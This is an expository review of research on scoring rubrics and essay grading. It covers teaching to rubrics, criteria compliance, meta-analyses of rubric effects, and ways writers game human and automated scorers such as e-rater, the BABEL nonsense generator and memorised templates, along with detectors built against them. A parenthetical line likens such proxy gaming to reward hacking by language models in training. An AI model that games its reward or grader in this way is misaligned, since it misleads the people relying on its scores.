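Hillocks also had no interviews from before the tests began. Perhaps teachers in Illinois and Texas had taught the five-paragraph essay for decades, and officials built the tests around what schools already did. Newfields's review mentions other reasons to teach the formula: most school writing textbooks favoured traditional forms, and formulaic essays are quicker to mark for a teacher who sees 130 pupils a day. But teachers in New York and Kentucky presumably had similar textbooks and too many pupils as well, so these pressures don't easily explain why so few of them mentioned the formula. The tests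 probably made a difference, though the interviews can't show how large.

### A better rubric also drives teaching

Hillocks helped Maine West, a high school near Chicago, try a different approach. Ninth-graders spent five or six weeks learning to support a claim with evidence, explain why the evidence supported it, and deal with rebuttals. At the start and end of the year, they wrote about a security policy at a fictional school or shopping mall. The school gave them the policy, tables of figures on crime and attendance, and a page of comments from people involved.

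Raters scored essays from a random sample of about half the pupils in each class, without knowing whether each essay came from the start or the end of the year. Scores rose by more than 1.2 standard deviations, a very large gain.

Hillocks gave the mall question to tenth-graders at a Chicago public school and to other classes. In the essays from the start of the year, most pupils avoided the evidence they were given and wrote down their opinions. He blames the way Illinois schools had taught them, although pupils anywhere might find tables of figures hard to use. Whatever the reason, supplying the information was not enough, and pupils started using it after someone taught them how.

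But this was also teaching to a rubric. Hillocks wrote a scoring guide that gave credit for evidence, explanations and rebuttals, and the teachers taught all three. Pupils who have practised a set of criteria all year ought to do better on them, and the article reports no comparison group. Still, the essay he prints is a better argument than the Texas samples. Its writer shows that crime at the school grew faster than enrolment, and admits that more cameras would cost money. If written criteria can lead to an essay like this, the trouble in Texas had more to do with what graders rewarded than with the use of criteria.

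The Maine West essays may have been no more varied, though, because every pupil had the same tables and had learned the same parts of an argument.

Kohn (2006) argues in *The Trouble with Rubrics* that better design can't fix rubrics, because a list of criteria cannot capture the quality of a piece of writing. He allows that a teacher might usefully consult a rubric when planning a unit, as long as it doesn't drive the teaching. Hillocks's results weigh against the stronger version of this view, because New York and Kentucky also had written criteria, yet almost none of the teachers there talked about the formula.

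### Vermont without the high stakes

In the early 1990s, Vermont began to assess mathematics by portfolio. Fourth graders picked five to seven of their best pieces from the year, and teachers from other classes scored each piece on seven criteria, four about solving the problem and three about explaining the solution.

Stecher and Mitchell (1995), in *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, studied how a scoring rubric affected lessons. They randomly selected 20 teachers from schools with a range of test results, surveyed them in writing, and interviewed each by telephone for an hour. Almost all the teachers said that the rubric influenced which skills they taught, and the seven skills they named most often were all in it. Teachers also turned down useful problems if pupils' answers could not earn marks on all seven criteria. One teacher said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."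 Stecher and Mitchell called this "rubric-driven instruction".

Stecher and Mitchell think that many teachers relied on the rubric because they were unsure of the subject. Vermont had asked them to teach something new with limited help. Four in ten struggled to define mathematical problem solving, and the rubric gave them a concrete goal. Fear of sanctions doesn't explain this reliance well, because the consequences were still mild, although teachers realised that they might become serious later.

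If that is right, teachers should depend on the rubric less as they learn more. In the study, though, new and experienced teachers gave much the same answers, as did teachers who had attended more training and those who had attended less. But a sample of 20 teachers is too small to reveal anything except a large difference, and all the evidence is what teachers said about their own lessons.

The rubric also broadened what these teachers taught. Before the portfolios, neither problem solving nor mathematical explanation was prominent in lessons. Afterwards, every teacher reported giving problem solving far more attention, and teachers said they had learned that mathematics was more than computation. Whether a rubric narrows teaching therefore depends on what it replaces. Teaching to seven criteria is a big improvement on arithmetic drill, but a teacher who already taught problem solving well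 might have to drop good material to fit them.

Reformers had wanted assessment to drive teaching in this way. In Education Week (1995), a teacher named Cooley praised portfolios for forcing teachers to get pupils to produce work that looks good in a portfolio. Hillocks, too, admired Kentucky's portfolios partly for what they led teachers to teach. Whether people call this reform or teaching to the test tends to depend on whether they like the criteria.

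The freedom that helped Vermont's teachers also made the scores hard to interpret. Seventy per cent of the teachers gave individual help to pupils who needed it, and a quarter first prepared the class with a simpler version of a portfolio problem. One described rewording the problem and changing the numbers, then setting the original. This is sensible teaching, but a grader can't tell whether the pupil solved a new problem or repeated an exercise. RAND's *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) concluded that the programme's effects on teaching were promising, but that it had so far largely failed to produce good data on pupils.

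### When every piece must show every feature

The Vermont teachers' habit of rejecting problems suggests that scoring every piece on every criterion can narrow the work, largely regardless of what the criteria are. Graders scored each piece on all seven, so a problem that let pupils excel on only four was a bad choice for a portfolio. Scoring the portfolio as a whole would have been easy and would have let different pieces show different strengths.

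One criterion also pushed pupils to extend their solutions to more complicated situations by giving credit for doing so. A couple of teachers found this unnatural for children of that age, and one remarked that people who have just solved a problem don't ask how to apply it to the rest of their lives. But a pupil who left this step out of the pieces in a portfolio would lose marks on each one.

For a time, England required 11-year-olds to show every feature on a list in their writing to reach a given standard, though the authorities later relaxed the rule. Under the strict rule, pupils could not make up for a weakness on one criterion with strength on another, as they can when marks are added up. If the list included semicolons, for example, a child who wrote a superb story without one would miss the standard, so a sensible teacher would make sure that every child used one, whether or not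 the story needed it.

Designers can probably reduce narrowing without giving up written criteria if they keep the same rubric rows but let pupils reach the top score through more than one combination of strengths. This would be fairly easy to test.

Rubrics can also narrow teaching by what they omit. For *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) about Style*, Vanguri collected 120 rubrics from American college writing teachers in 2009. Only 23 contained the word "style", and all but one of those listed it in the bottom half. Many of the others may have covered tone or word choice without using the word "style", so the count doesn't show that the teachers ignored it. But if college students treat rubrics as the Vermont teachers did, many will conclude that style matters little.

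### "Vacuous" writing, and writing that is all alike

In *Writing to the Rubric*, Mabry (1999) extended the argument from teaching to student writing. She argued that standardised assessment makes scores more reliable and schools easier to rank, but that good writing demands individual expression, so standardised writing is not good writing. In her subtitle, she blames the lingering effects of traditional standardised tests, whose practices had carried over to the grading of essays.

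The best-known evidence for her view comes from Kohn, who quotes her as citing research in which following the rubric tended to raise scores but "produced 'vacuous' writing". He does not say whose research it was, how many essays it covered, or who judged them vacuous, so the quotation adds little to what a reader can already see in the Texas samples.

The word also describes how good the essays were, whereas narrowing concerns how alike they were. Hillocks comes closest to addressing that. According to the Shiken review, his book describes a "homogenization of writing" in Illinois, which he traces to the state's sample papers and detailed questions. But sample papers are a poor guide to how varied ordinary essays were, because officials choose them to illustrate the scores and may prefer the most typical ones. The interviews are better evidence. If 72% of the people Hillocks's team spoke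 to in Illinois described teaching by formula, then pupils' essays very probably had more similar layouts than they would have had otherwise. We can infer little from this about whether their arguments or sentences also grew more alike.

To find out whether a rubric changed student writing, a researcher could compare random essays written before a state introduced it with random essays written afterwards on similar questions. Essays from a state that kept its old test over the same years would help to rule out other causes, such as a new textbook. Hillocks's article and Stecher and Mitchell's study rely mostly on what teachers said and contain no comparison of this kind.

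One account of work becoming more alike concerns a kindergarten drawing test. A magazine for educators published it as a success story, and Thomas Newkirk, an English professor at the University of New Hampshire, later retold it in an essay for Education Week. To prepare her class for the test, a teacher showed the children a picture that had earned a 4 and pointed out the green and brown ground, the tree, the sky, the clouds and the sun. In a picture that had earned a 3, the tree, clouds and sun were less clearly defined. The children drew their own pictures, rated their partners' work, and kept improving their drawings until each one had reached level 4 or gone up by at least a level.

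Newkirk chose the story because it appalled him. It describes only one class, and nobody counted the trees before and after. But the narrowing is hard to doubt here, because all the children were revising towards the same picture.

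## What students do when they are given the criteria

The kindergarten children knew what earned a 4 before they started. Many university students also know how they will be graded, because lecturers commonly hand out the criteria with the assignment. Supporters of this practice expect better work because students no longer have to guess what the grader wants, but critics expect students to meet the criteria and do nothing more.

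### Criteria compliance

In *Assessment as learning*, the education researcher Harry Torrance (2007) drew on a study of post-secondary education and training to argue that explicit objectives, criteria and feedback can come to dominate learning. He called this "criteria compliance". He wants education to produce independent thinkers, and fears that students who follow preset criteria will rely on surface strategies and think alike.

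Suppose a pupil writing about the main street wants to describe a single day there, from the first delivery van to the last bus, and let the argument come out of the details. The rubric's criteria are a clear claim, relevant reasons and one point per paragraph. A generous grader might give her description high marks, but an ordinary essay is a much safer way to earn them, so she sensibly writes that instead. Her classmates have the same rubric, and if enough of them drop their odd ideas for the same reason, the essays will be more alike.

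Kohn objects most to giving students the rubric, writing that "all bets are off" once they have it. A Michigan teacher, Mindy Nathan, told him by email that her students seemed "unable to function unless every required item is spelled out" and were unwilling to take risks. He also quotes a sixth-grader who said, "I'm more focused on being correct than on being honest in my writing."

The sixth-grader's account is weak evidence against rubrics, though. The pupil worried about the grade "even if she's handed out a rubric", which suggests that being graded caused the worry and the rubric didn't relieve it. Kohn thinks "especially" would often fit better than "even", but the pupil wrote "even". He also cites psychological research in which students who paid too much attention to how well they were doing thought more superficially and gave up sooner. This is better evidence than an email, but,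 as Kohn says, it applies to any assessment that keeps students asking how they are doing. A rubric could make students more preoccupied with that question by giving them more criteria to worry about, or less so by making clear what the teacher wants.

Kohn adapted his essay from his foreword to Maja Wilson's *Rethinking Rubrics in Writing Assessment* (2006). Wilson argues that rubrics strip out the complexity that makes writing good. She wants readers to let each piece of writing "suggest its own evaluative criteria", so students would have no list to comply with.

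### Quality that no list predicts

D. Royce Sadler, an Australian specialist in university assessment, developed a similar idea in much more detail. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) begins with the observation that graders form a view of the whole essay while noticing particular strengths and faults, rather than going through it once for each criterion. Some of what they notice may not be among the criteria.

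Suppose the pupil takes the risk and hands in her piece about a day on the main street, and the grader thinks it is the best in the pile. Its details build the case without stating it, and the rubric has no row for that. If the grader sticks to the rubric, the mark will be too low, but adding extra credit under organisation would make that score false even if the total came out right. Sadler accepts neither, because a teacher who hands out a fixed list of criteria has in effect promised that nothing else will count. He reports that graders commonly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves, and that they are reluctant to tell students or colleagues.

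A longer list of criteria would not help much. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler once assembled more than 50 from published lists, and could have added more. Criteria also interact. Whether a confident tone is a virtue or a fault depends on how well the essay is supported, and adding up separate scores for tone and evidence misses this. Six criteria can interact in 15 pairs and more than 40 larger groups. Some qualities that experienced readers recognise may also be impossible to put into words.

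He proposes a two-part test for any set of criteria. First, nobody should be able to find work that is strong on every criterion but not good, which is close to Wiggins's rule about gaming. Second, nobody should be able to find outstanding work that fails to excel on every criterion. The second part is the one that matters for narrowing, because a rubric that fails it penalises unusual excellence.

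Sadler bases his account on conversations with academics and gives no figures for how often these problems arise. He is also writing about graders, not students. His argument implies that rubrics narrow students' work only if students notice that unlisted qualities earn nothing and stop attempting them. That seems likely enough, but his article contains no evidence of it.

*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) recounts Sadler's later argument, from 2014, that students may not understand written criteria because words can't convey what a standard means. If so, a rubric is a vague guide, and it is hard to see how it could push a whole class towards the same essay. This fits with his earlier position only if students who can't grasp what "well organised" means seize on something they can grasp, such as the number of paragraphs. The surface strategies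 Torrance describes would then result from poor understanding as much as from cynicism.

### The defenders' reply

*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) took 93 passages from 27 critical publications and looked for the evidence behind each complaint. With few exceptions, it found that evidence "neither direct nor strong". Several critics relied on anecdotes and personal experience, and a number had a narrow idea of what rubrics are for, often assuming that people use them only in high-stakes tests and other final grading.

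Their abstract mentions six themes. Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, an article for teachers, summarise the review under five, with a reply to each:

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Rubrics standardise assessment and narrow the curriculum | High stakes cause this, and it is less of an issue when students use rubrics formatively |
| Students comply with the criteria and do no more | Research tends to show the opposite: students use rubrics to understand expectations, manage their learning and improve their work |
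| Handing out a rubric is too simple a step to work | The criticism lacks evidence, and some studies suggest that simple uses can work |
| No list of criteria is complete, and scoring the parts misses the whole | Most of this rests on Sadler's 2009 article, which is mainly anecdotal |
| Good criteria depend on the context | The criticism lacks evidence, and teachers can tailor a rubric to its purpose |

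The complaint about anecdotes is fair to Kohn but less fair to Torrance, who was reporting a funded study. The complaint about high stakes does not apply to Kohn, because he was writing about rubrics that teachers use in their own classrooms.

Teachers in Vermont and Illinois taught to the rubric or the formula even though the stakes were low, which is also evidence against blaming high stakes for the distortions.

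The studies that supposedly show the opposite of compliance don't rule it out, because a compliant student would also understand what the teacher expects, check her draft against the criteria and get a better mark. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to measure something the rubric doesn't mention, such as whether fewer students attempt an unusual form once they have the rubric.

Campbell and Bokhove contrast Sadler's anecdotes with a stronger study by Bloxham and colleagues (2011), but that study supports him. It found that graders in British universities tended to make a holistic judgement first and turn to the criteria afterwards, much as he had described. Sadler also claims that lists of criteria are incomplete. One brilliant essay that scores badly on a particular rubric is enough to prove this for that rubric, though only a count of such essays would show whether it matters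 much in practice.

A lack of evidence of harm counts against the critics only if researchers have looked for harm where it is likely to occur. The defenders of rubrics acknowledge this difficulty. Jonsson and colleagues, including the two researchers who wrote the 2020 review, write of "a limited and incomplete picture" of the possible harm from using rubrics formatively.

### What the experiments measured

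The best evidence for rubrics comes from studies that compared students given a rubric with students given none. *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 23 such studies. Self-regulated learning means planning and checking one's own work, and self-efficacy is a student's belief that she can do the task. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

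| Outcome | Studies | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, all results | 21 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| Performance, corrected for moderate publication bias | 21 | 0.45 | not given |
| Performance, corrected for severe publication bias | 21 | 0.33 | not given |
| Self-regulated learning | 5 | 0.23 | −0.15 to 0.60 |
| Self-efficacy | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 |

(The article's abstract prints the interval for 0.57 beside the corrected figure of 0.45, and gives a far wider interval for self-efficacy, from −0.81 to 0.91.)

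The researchers prefer an estimate of 0.45 for the effect on performance. If marks follow a bell curve, this puts the average student with a rubric ahead of about 67% of students without one, a substantial gain for something so easy to provide. A separate analysis of 12 studies that tested students before and after found a similar effect of 0.38. But results varied greatly between studies, and the researchers predict that the effect in a new study could fall anywhere from −0.56 to 1.70. A teacher who hands out a rubric can reasonably hope for an improvement, but it isn't guaranteed.

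The evidence that rubrics improve students' confidence and self-regulation is much weaker. The interval for the effect on self-regulated learning includes zero, and in the three studies that allowed Panadero and colleagues to measure how much students improved, the effect was only 0.05. An earlier meta-analysis by Panadero, Jonsson and Juan Botella found that students who used rubrics reported lower self-efficacy afterwards than those who did not.

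Even the gain in performance is hard to attribute to the rubric alone. Most of the studies combined it with other help, such as feedback, self-assessment or model assignments. Panadero and colleagues also point out that rubrics are used to measure the improvement, which may enlarge the effect. If a driving school tells half its learners that the examiner watches for mirror checks, those learners will score higher. They may also drive better, since checking mirrors matters, but we can't tell from their scores how much better.

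Apart from one study of engagement, which the researchers set aside, the experiments in the meta-analysis supplied results on marks, study habits and confidence, but not on how varied the students' work was. If every student in a rubric group had written much the same good essay, that would have counted as a success in the meta-analysis. Ellison's newer review would not have revealed the similarity either, since she judges a rubric by student outcomes and by what staff and students think of it.

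So the positive evidence answers the criticism that rubrics are useless to students, but it doesn't show whether rubrics narrow what students write. This is frustrating, because the experiments had the right design to find out. If the researchers kept the essays, someone could still compare how varied they were in each group.

*The impact of rubrics and scripts* offers a hint that the strongest students benefit most from a rubric. In its quasi-experiment on group tasks with 134 econometrics students, those who started with very high marks gained more from the rubric. Critics might expect the opposite, since the ablest students have more to offer that the rubric doesn't list. But econometrics leaves less room for an unexpected answer than story writing does.

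### What the successful uses share

Jonsson and colleagues investigated why rubrics helped so much in some studies and not at all in others. They took the 15 best studies from the meta-analysis and split them at the median effect size of 0.41. In the studies with larger effects, teachers usually explained what the criteria meant and how to use them. Students also wrote a draft, got feedback on it or assessed it themselves, and then revised it.

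In a successful 2008 study by Heidi Andrade and colleagues, elementary school pupils underlined a key phrase in the rubric with a coloured pencil, such as "clearly states an opinion", then underlined the place in their draft where they had done it. If they couldn't find one, they wrote themselves a reminder to fix it in the final draft. They did this for nearly all the criteria, and the effect sizes ranged from 0.66 to 0.99. Giacumo and colleagues (2013) gave university students a link to a rubric in an online discussion forum without teaching them how to use it, and the effect sizes were close to zero.

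The pattern has exceptions. According to the review's table, three of the six less successful studies included both an explanation of the rubric and a chance to revise. Jonsson and colleagues attribute some of these results to the rubrics. In one study, fourth-graders had to say whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals, and the criteria rewarded scientific words and plenty of detail. Help with those criteria would not teach a child how sugar dissolves. In another, the rubric's format was too hard for primary pupils to interpret. Jonsson and colleagues recommend treating their findings as hypotheses.

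In *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, Andrade (2001) gave eighth-graders rubrics for three essays. On average, they scored higher than the control group on only one of them.

In the coloured-pencil exercise, students find a phrase in the rubric, look for evidence of it in their draft, and add whatever is missing. This is a good way to teach a child to revise, and it is also direct practice in complying with criteria. If rubrics do narrow student work, the most effective way of teaching with them probably narrows it most, because it gets students to follow the criteria. Work would then stay more varied where rubrics are poorly implemented, because students ignore them.

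### Toys, creatures and borrowed tails

A direct test of narrowing would be to withhold the rubric from some students and compare the originality of the two groups' work. Engineering teachers have begun to try removing the rubric. *An Uncharted Territory* (Ziaeefard, 2024) describes work in progress at Ohio State University to end students' dependence on it in final-year design projects. Psychologists have gone further with the related question of how seeing someone else's ideas first affects people's own.

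Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, asked 94 psychology students to invent toys and, in a separate task, creatures for an imaginary planet like Earth. Before each task, 50 students looked at three example drawings for 90 seconds, and the other 44 saw none. The example toys all involved a ball, electronics and vigorous physical activity. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. The students then had 20 minutes to draw as many new and different designs as they could, without being able to see the examples.

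| Share of designs with the feature | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toys: ball | 11% | 31% |
| Toys: physical activity | 23% | 39% |
| Toys: electronics | 30% | 35% |
| Creatures: antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Creatures: tail | 15% | 37% |
| Creatures: four legs | 14% | 19% |

Both groups produced about three designs per person for each task, so the examples didn't reduce the number of designs. But they raised the share of designs containing each of the three features, on average from 22% to 35% for toys and from 11% to 24% for creatures.

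In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues put a 23-minute task between the examples and the drawing, and the effect did not shrink significantly. In a third, they told some students to make their creatures very different from the examples, but these students copied just as much. Students told to imitate the examples copied more, so the instructions had been clear enough. People apparently borrow features without meaning to and can't easily stop. Ward, Patterson and colleagues note that design engineers working on spill-proof cups also borrowed features from examples, even when told not to copy.

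High stakes don't easily explain this narrowing. The students still drew tails, even though they were taking part to fulfil a course requirement, had no reason to comply, and were doing a task that rewarded novelty, if anything.

The experiment only loosely resembles what happens in a classroom, however. The students saw pictures, whereas a rubric is mostly words. The researchers counted three features they had planted in the pictures and did not measure how alike the designs were in other respects. Those features, such as a tail, also did not make a creature better, whereas a good criterion describes a quality that improves the work.

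Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed people examples with features related to hostility, and people added hostile features of their own that appeared in none of the examples. The effect was similar when people only unscrambled sentences with a mildly hostile theme beforehand, so words can steer people too. Replacing a sample essay with an abstract description may therefore not remove the sample's influence, though a theme in a word puzzle is quite different from a criterion that students know they must meet.

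This research should also worry critics who want to replace rubrics with examples. Sadler wants students to learn what quality is by judging many pieces of real work. If those pieces have a lot in common, students may pick up the shared features as well as learning to recognize quality.

George and Wiley (2020), in *Need Something Different?*, describe a default tendency to rely on familiar, easily remembered ideas when inventing new ones. Without a rubric or an example, then, a pupil who has spent years writing five-paragraph essays might just write another one.

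### When shared criteria help and when they constrain

Nobody can yet determine the conditions from a single experiment, but the evidence on marks can be compared with the evidence on conformity.

The wording of the criteria probably matters a great deal. Campbell and Bokhove borrow two examples from the assessment researcher Susan Brookhart. A history rubric can ask for three sources or for a variety of relevant, credible ones, and an English rubric can ask for five paragraphs or for a compelling thesis. If thirty students all write five paragraphs, their essays will have the same shape, but thirty compelling theses can have little in common. This fits Ellison's report that the critics' charge is strongest against overly detailed or prescriptive criteria. However, students need more help to understand the vaguer criteria, and graders will probably agree less when applying them.

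The harm examples do also seems to depend on which ones students see and how they see them. Smith and colleagues deliberately gave the three examples in their experiments shared features. Three excellent essays with different structures give a class less to copy in common than a single model like the one the kindergarten teacher showed. The quality of the examples may matter too. In an experiment with 102 Midwestern high-school students, judges rated drawings as more creative when students had first seen creative examples than when they had seen ordinary examples or none. *Formulating or Fixating* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found that the effects of examples on problem solving varied with the design of the interface that presented them.

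Students have the most to gain from being told what a kind of writing involves when they are new to it, and they may also have less originality to lose at that stage. Campbell and Bokhove therefore suggest a "disappearing rubric", in which the teacher removes parts over the year as students absorb the criteria. This would be sensible even if rubrics turned out to narrow students' work only mildly.

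Timing looks like the most promising condition. Students who get the criteria before writing can use them to decide what to attempt, and this is when they are most likely to drop an unusual idea. If they get the criteria after a first draft, they have already committed to an idea and can use the criteria to improve it. Panadero and colleagues wanted to compare the two approaches but couldn't, because students had the rubric from the start in the vast majority of their studies.

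Only one of the 15 studies that Jonsson and colleagues examined withheld the full rubric until after the first draft. Lipnevich, Panadero and Calistro (2022) had teachers discuss the list of criteria with high-school students at the outset, but the students did not see the descriptions of each level until they revised. Some students also worked with sample essays. The effect sizes ranged from 0.92 to 1.62, and the upper figure was the largest in the 15 studies. This is a single study and it measured marks, so it can't show that withholding the full rubric preserves variety. It does suggest that teachers could try this without losing the gains in marks.

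## How scores rise without better writing

A student's mark can rise because the essay is better or because it contains more of what graders take as a sign of quality. The experiments on giving students rubrics could not fully separate these two causes, because the researchers also used rubrics to measure improvement.

Graders rely on signs of quality because they have only a few minutes for each essay. A visitor who sees bookshelves on three walls of a house will assume that the owner is well read, and will usually be right, but interior decorators buy books by the foot. The comparison comes from *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) by Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The books are a proxy for reading, meaning a feature that usually goes with a quality and is easier to see. A writer games a grader by supplying the proxy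 without the quality. (When a language model does something similar in training, developers call it reward hacking.)

### Longer essays get higher scores

In March 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, the US college-entrance exam. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) reports that Perelman told a conference panel that longer essays seemed to score higher regardless of content, and a man from the College Board disagreed. Perelman then entered the scores and lengths of sample essays into a spreadsheet. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Obfuscate Your Way to the Top*, the shortest essays, typically 100 words, got the lowest score, 1, and the longest, about 400 words, got the highest, 6. Perelman said that anyone who graded the essays by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time.

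Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, researchers at the College Board, replied with a much larger sample in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, counting the words in 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. The correlation between length and score was .62, and length accounted for 39% of the variation in scores. Perelman's figure was probably higher because many of his essays were samples for training graders, which leave out many of the ambiguous essays in the middle of the score range.

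Still, 39% is a lot for something the scoring criteria don't mention. The published averages imply that an essay 100 words longer than another scored about 1.3 points higher on a scale from 2 to 12. Nothing else the researchers counted was nearly as strongly related to scores. Essays with five paragraphs had the highest average score, but the number of paragraphs made little difference among essays of the same length.

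Kobrin and colleagues answer that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and that graders are supposed to reward development. They also found a 220-word essay that scored 11 and a 329-word essay that scored 12. The disagreement is therefore about what the correlation means. UPI (2010) reported that Milo Beckman, a high-school student, had taken the SAT twice and received a higher score for his second essay, which he thought was longer but worse. He collected 115 results from fellow students, found that longer essays nearly always scored higher, and put the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance at 10 to the minus 18. This rules out coincidence, which the College Board wasn't claiming, but doesn't show whether adding words to an essay raises its score.

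Perelman's best argument, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, comes from comparing several sets of essays written under different time limits. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. He concludes that length matters so much only because short tests make people write about subjects they have hardly considered.

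But this pattern could also appear if graders were judging fairly. Students who have three days to write five to seven pages nearly all hand in five to seven pages, so length can't distinguish between them. In 25 minutes, some students fill two pages and others get stuck after one paragraph, and those who get stuck may well be the weaker writers. The correlation would therefore fall as students got more time, whether graders were rewarding length itself or the ability to develop an idea quickly.

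Kobrin and colleagues describe an experiment that would show whether padding an essay raises its score. Researchers would write pairs of essays on the same topic with the same examples, differing only in length, and have graders score them in the usual way. The College Board dropped the SAT essay for most students in 2021, but the experiment would be just as useful for any other timed essay.

### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

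A computer program can't be impressed by an essay, but it can count features that go with high scores from people. Since 1999 ETS has used a program called e-rater to do this. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version that measures ten features:

- the rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features)
- organisation, which compares the essay with a plan consisting of an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion
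- development, the average length of those parts
- how rare the words are, and how long they are (two features)
- how closely the vocabulary matches that of earlier essays on the same question at each score (two features)

The program converts each measurement into a standard score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the essay is above or below average on that feature. It multiplies each standard score by a weight and adds up the results. Finally, it rescales the total so that its scores have the same average and spread as a human grader's:

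score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Here the z's are the standard scores, the w's are the weights, and a and b rescale the total. ETS can set the weights by judgement or choose the ones that best predict human scores. In Attali and Burstein's models, organisation and development generally had the largest weights. Suppose development has a weight of 0.2. A student who lengthens every paragraph until the essay is two standard deviations above average on development adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the total in the brackets, regardless of the content of the extra sentences.

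None of these steps requires understanding the essay. The program's designers knew this and warned that agreement with human graders doesn't prove a program works. They pointed out that a program that measured only length would agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another, but would clearly not be valid.

Human graders may also pay less attention to content than one would hope. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises a study of essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, and TOEFL, an English test. Removing e-rater's two topic-related features barely reduced its agreement with human graders. The researchers concluded that those graders hadn't given content much weight. This goes too far, because the two features only compare vocabulary. Graders could have carefully judged whether each argument made sense,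 which neither feature could detect.

### People who set out to fool it

ETS invited 27 writers to try to fool e-rater for a study by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, *Stumping E-Rater* (2001). The writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it searched for, and asked each for essays that would score higher than they deserved and others that would score lower. Two trained graders and e-rater then scored the 63 essays from 1 to 6, with 0 for any that were off topic.

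Of the 30 essays that the writers expected to score too high, 26 got a higher score from e-rater than from the human graders, eight of them by two points or more. The writers had less success getting undeservedly low scores, which they managed with only 10 of 24 essays. The most successful trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Other writers rambled or missed the point while using relevant vocabulary and complicated sentences.

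On these essays, e-rater came within a point of the human graders about 65% of the time. In another ETS study that Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, the figure was 93% for GRE essays by people who weren't trying to trick it. A program can therefore agree closely with human graders on honest essays but much less closely once writers know what it counts. ETS later added filters for repetition and off-topic essays.

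In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It took one to three keywords and produced an essay whose sentences looked grammatical and used long, rare words but meant nothing. One essay on snow and holidays included the line "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Meeting once a week, the group took four weeks to write a program whose essays got high scores from all four scoring programs they could access.

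For the test of e-rater, Perelman paid to use ETS's practice website for the GRE. Of 38 BABEL essays, 16 got the top score of 6 and none got less than 4. All but two of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, which Perelman had achieved by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter essays. (His web page *BABEL Generator*, by Perelman, mentions another essay that got a 0, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.)

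These were practice scores. In the actual GRE, a person also reads every essay, and a second person grades it if the first disagrees widely with e-rater. BABEL's essays would not have earned high scores there, but they did show that e-rater's high scores didn't depend on an essay having any meaning.

### A detector for nonsense

ETS responded to the result by developing a way to detect BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 106,000 of these essays and found that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version scored them somewhat lower on most tasks, but still far higher than they deserved.

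The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts essays into groups, on e-rater's measurements of BABEL essays and real ones. It sorted all 41,260 new essays correctly, because the vocabulary of the BABEL essays was rarer than that of any real essay. The scoring formula had counted this rarity as a sign of excellent vocabulary.

To check whether the detector would wrongly flag honest students' work, the researchers also ran it on 434,656 real test essays. They report 76 flagged essays in the abstract, but their breakdown by task adds up to 90. Either number is about 0.02% of the essays, and human graders had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or judged them impossible to score.

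Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general approach. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words, and calculated the average similarity between all pairs of words in an essay. The words in BABEL's essays were mostly unrelated, so the essays scored low. This approach worked well for opinion essays but much less well for summaries of two sources, because many real summaries scored almost as low as BABEL's nonsense.

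Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem that didn't exist, because candidates can't run BABEL during an exam. He worried more about students who memorise impressive words and learn to inflate their sentences, and the detector would almost certainly miss their essays. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that text mixing sense and nonsense would be harder to catch than pure BABEL output.

Some evidence suggests that swapping words doesn't raise scores much. When an ETS experiment replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. But a student who has to remember the substitutions and use them correctly under time pressure may not manage many more.

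Memorising whole passages is a more practical way to cheat. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher on average than human graders did. They suggested one possible explanation, that coaching schools taught students to recite long passages. A human grader might notice that the passage didn't quite fit the question, while e-rater would give it credit for grammar and organisation.

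### Essays with blanks

Memorising a complete essay is risky when the test has many possible questions, so coaches sell templates, which are essays with blanks for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one found online, which has four blanks in more than 200 words. It opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing" something, and later includes the claim that the benefits of something are too great to ignore. A candidate could fill the blanks with school uniforms or closing the main street to cars, and most of the essay would stay the same.

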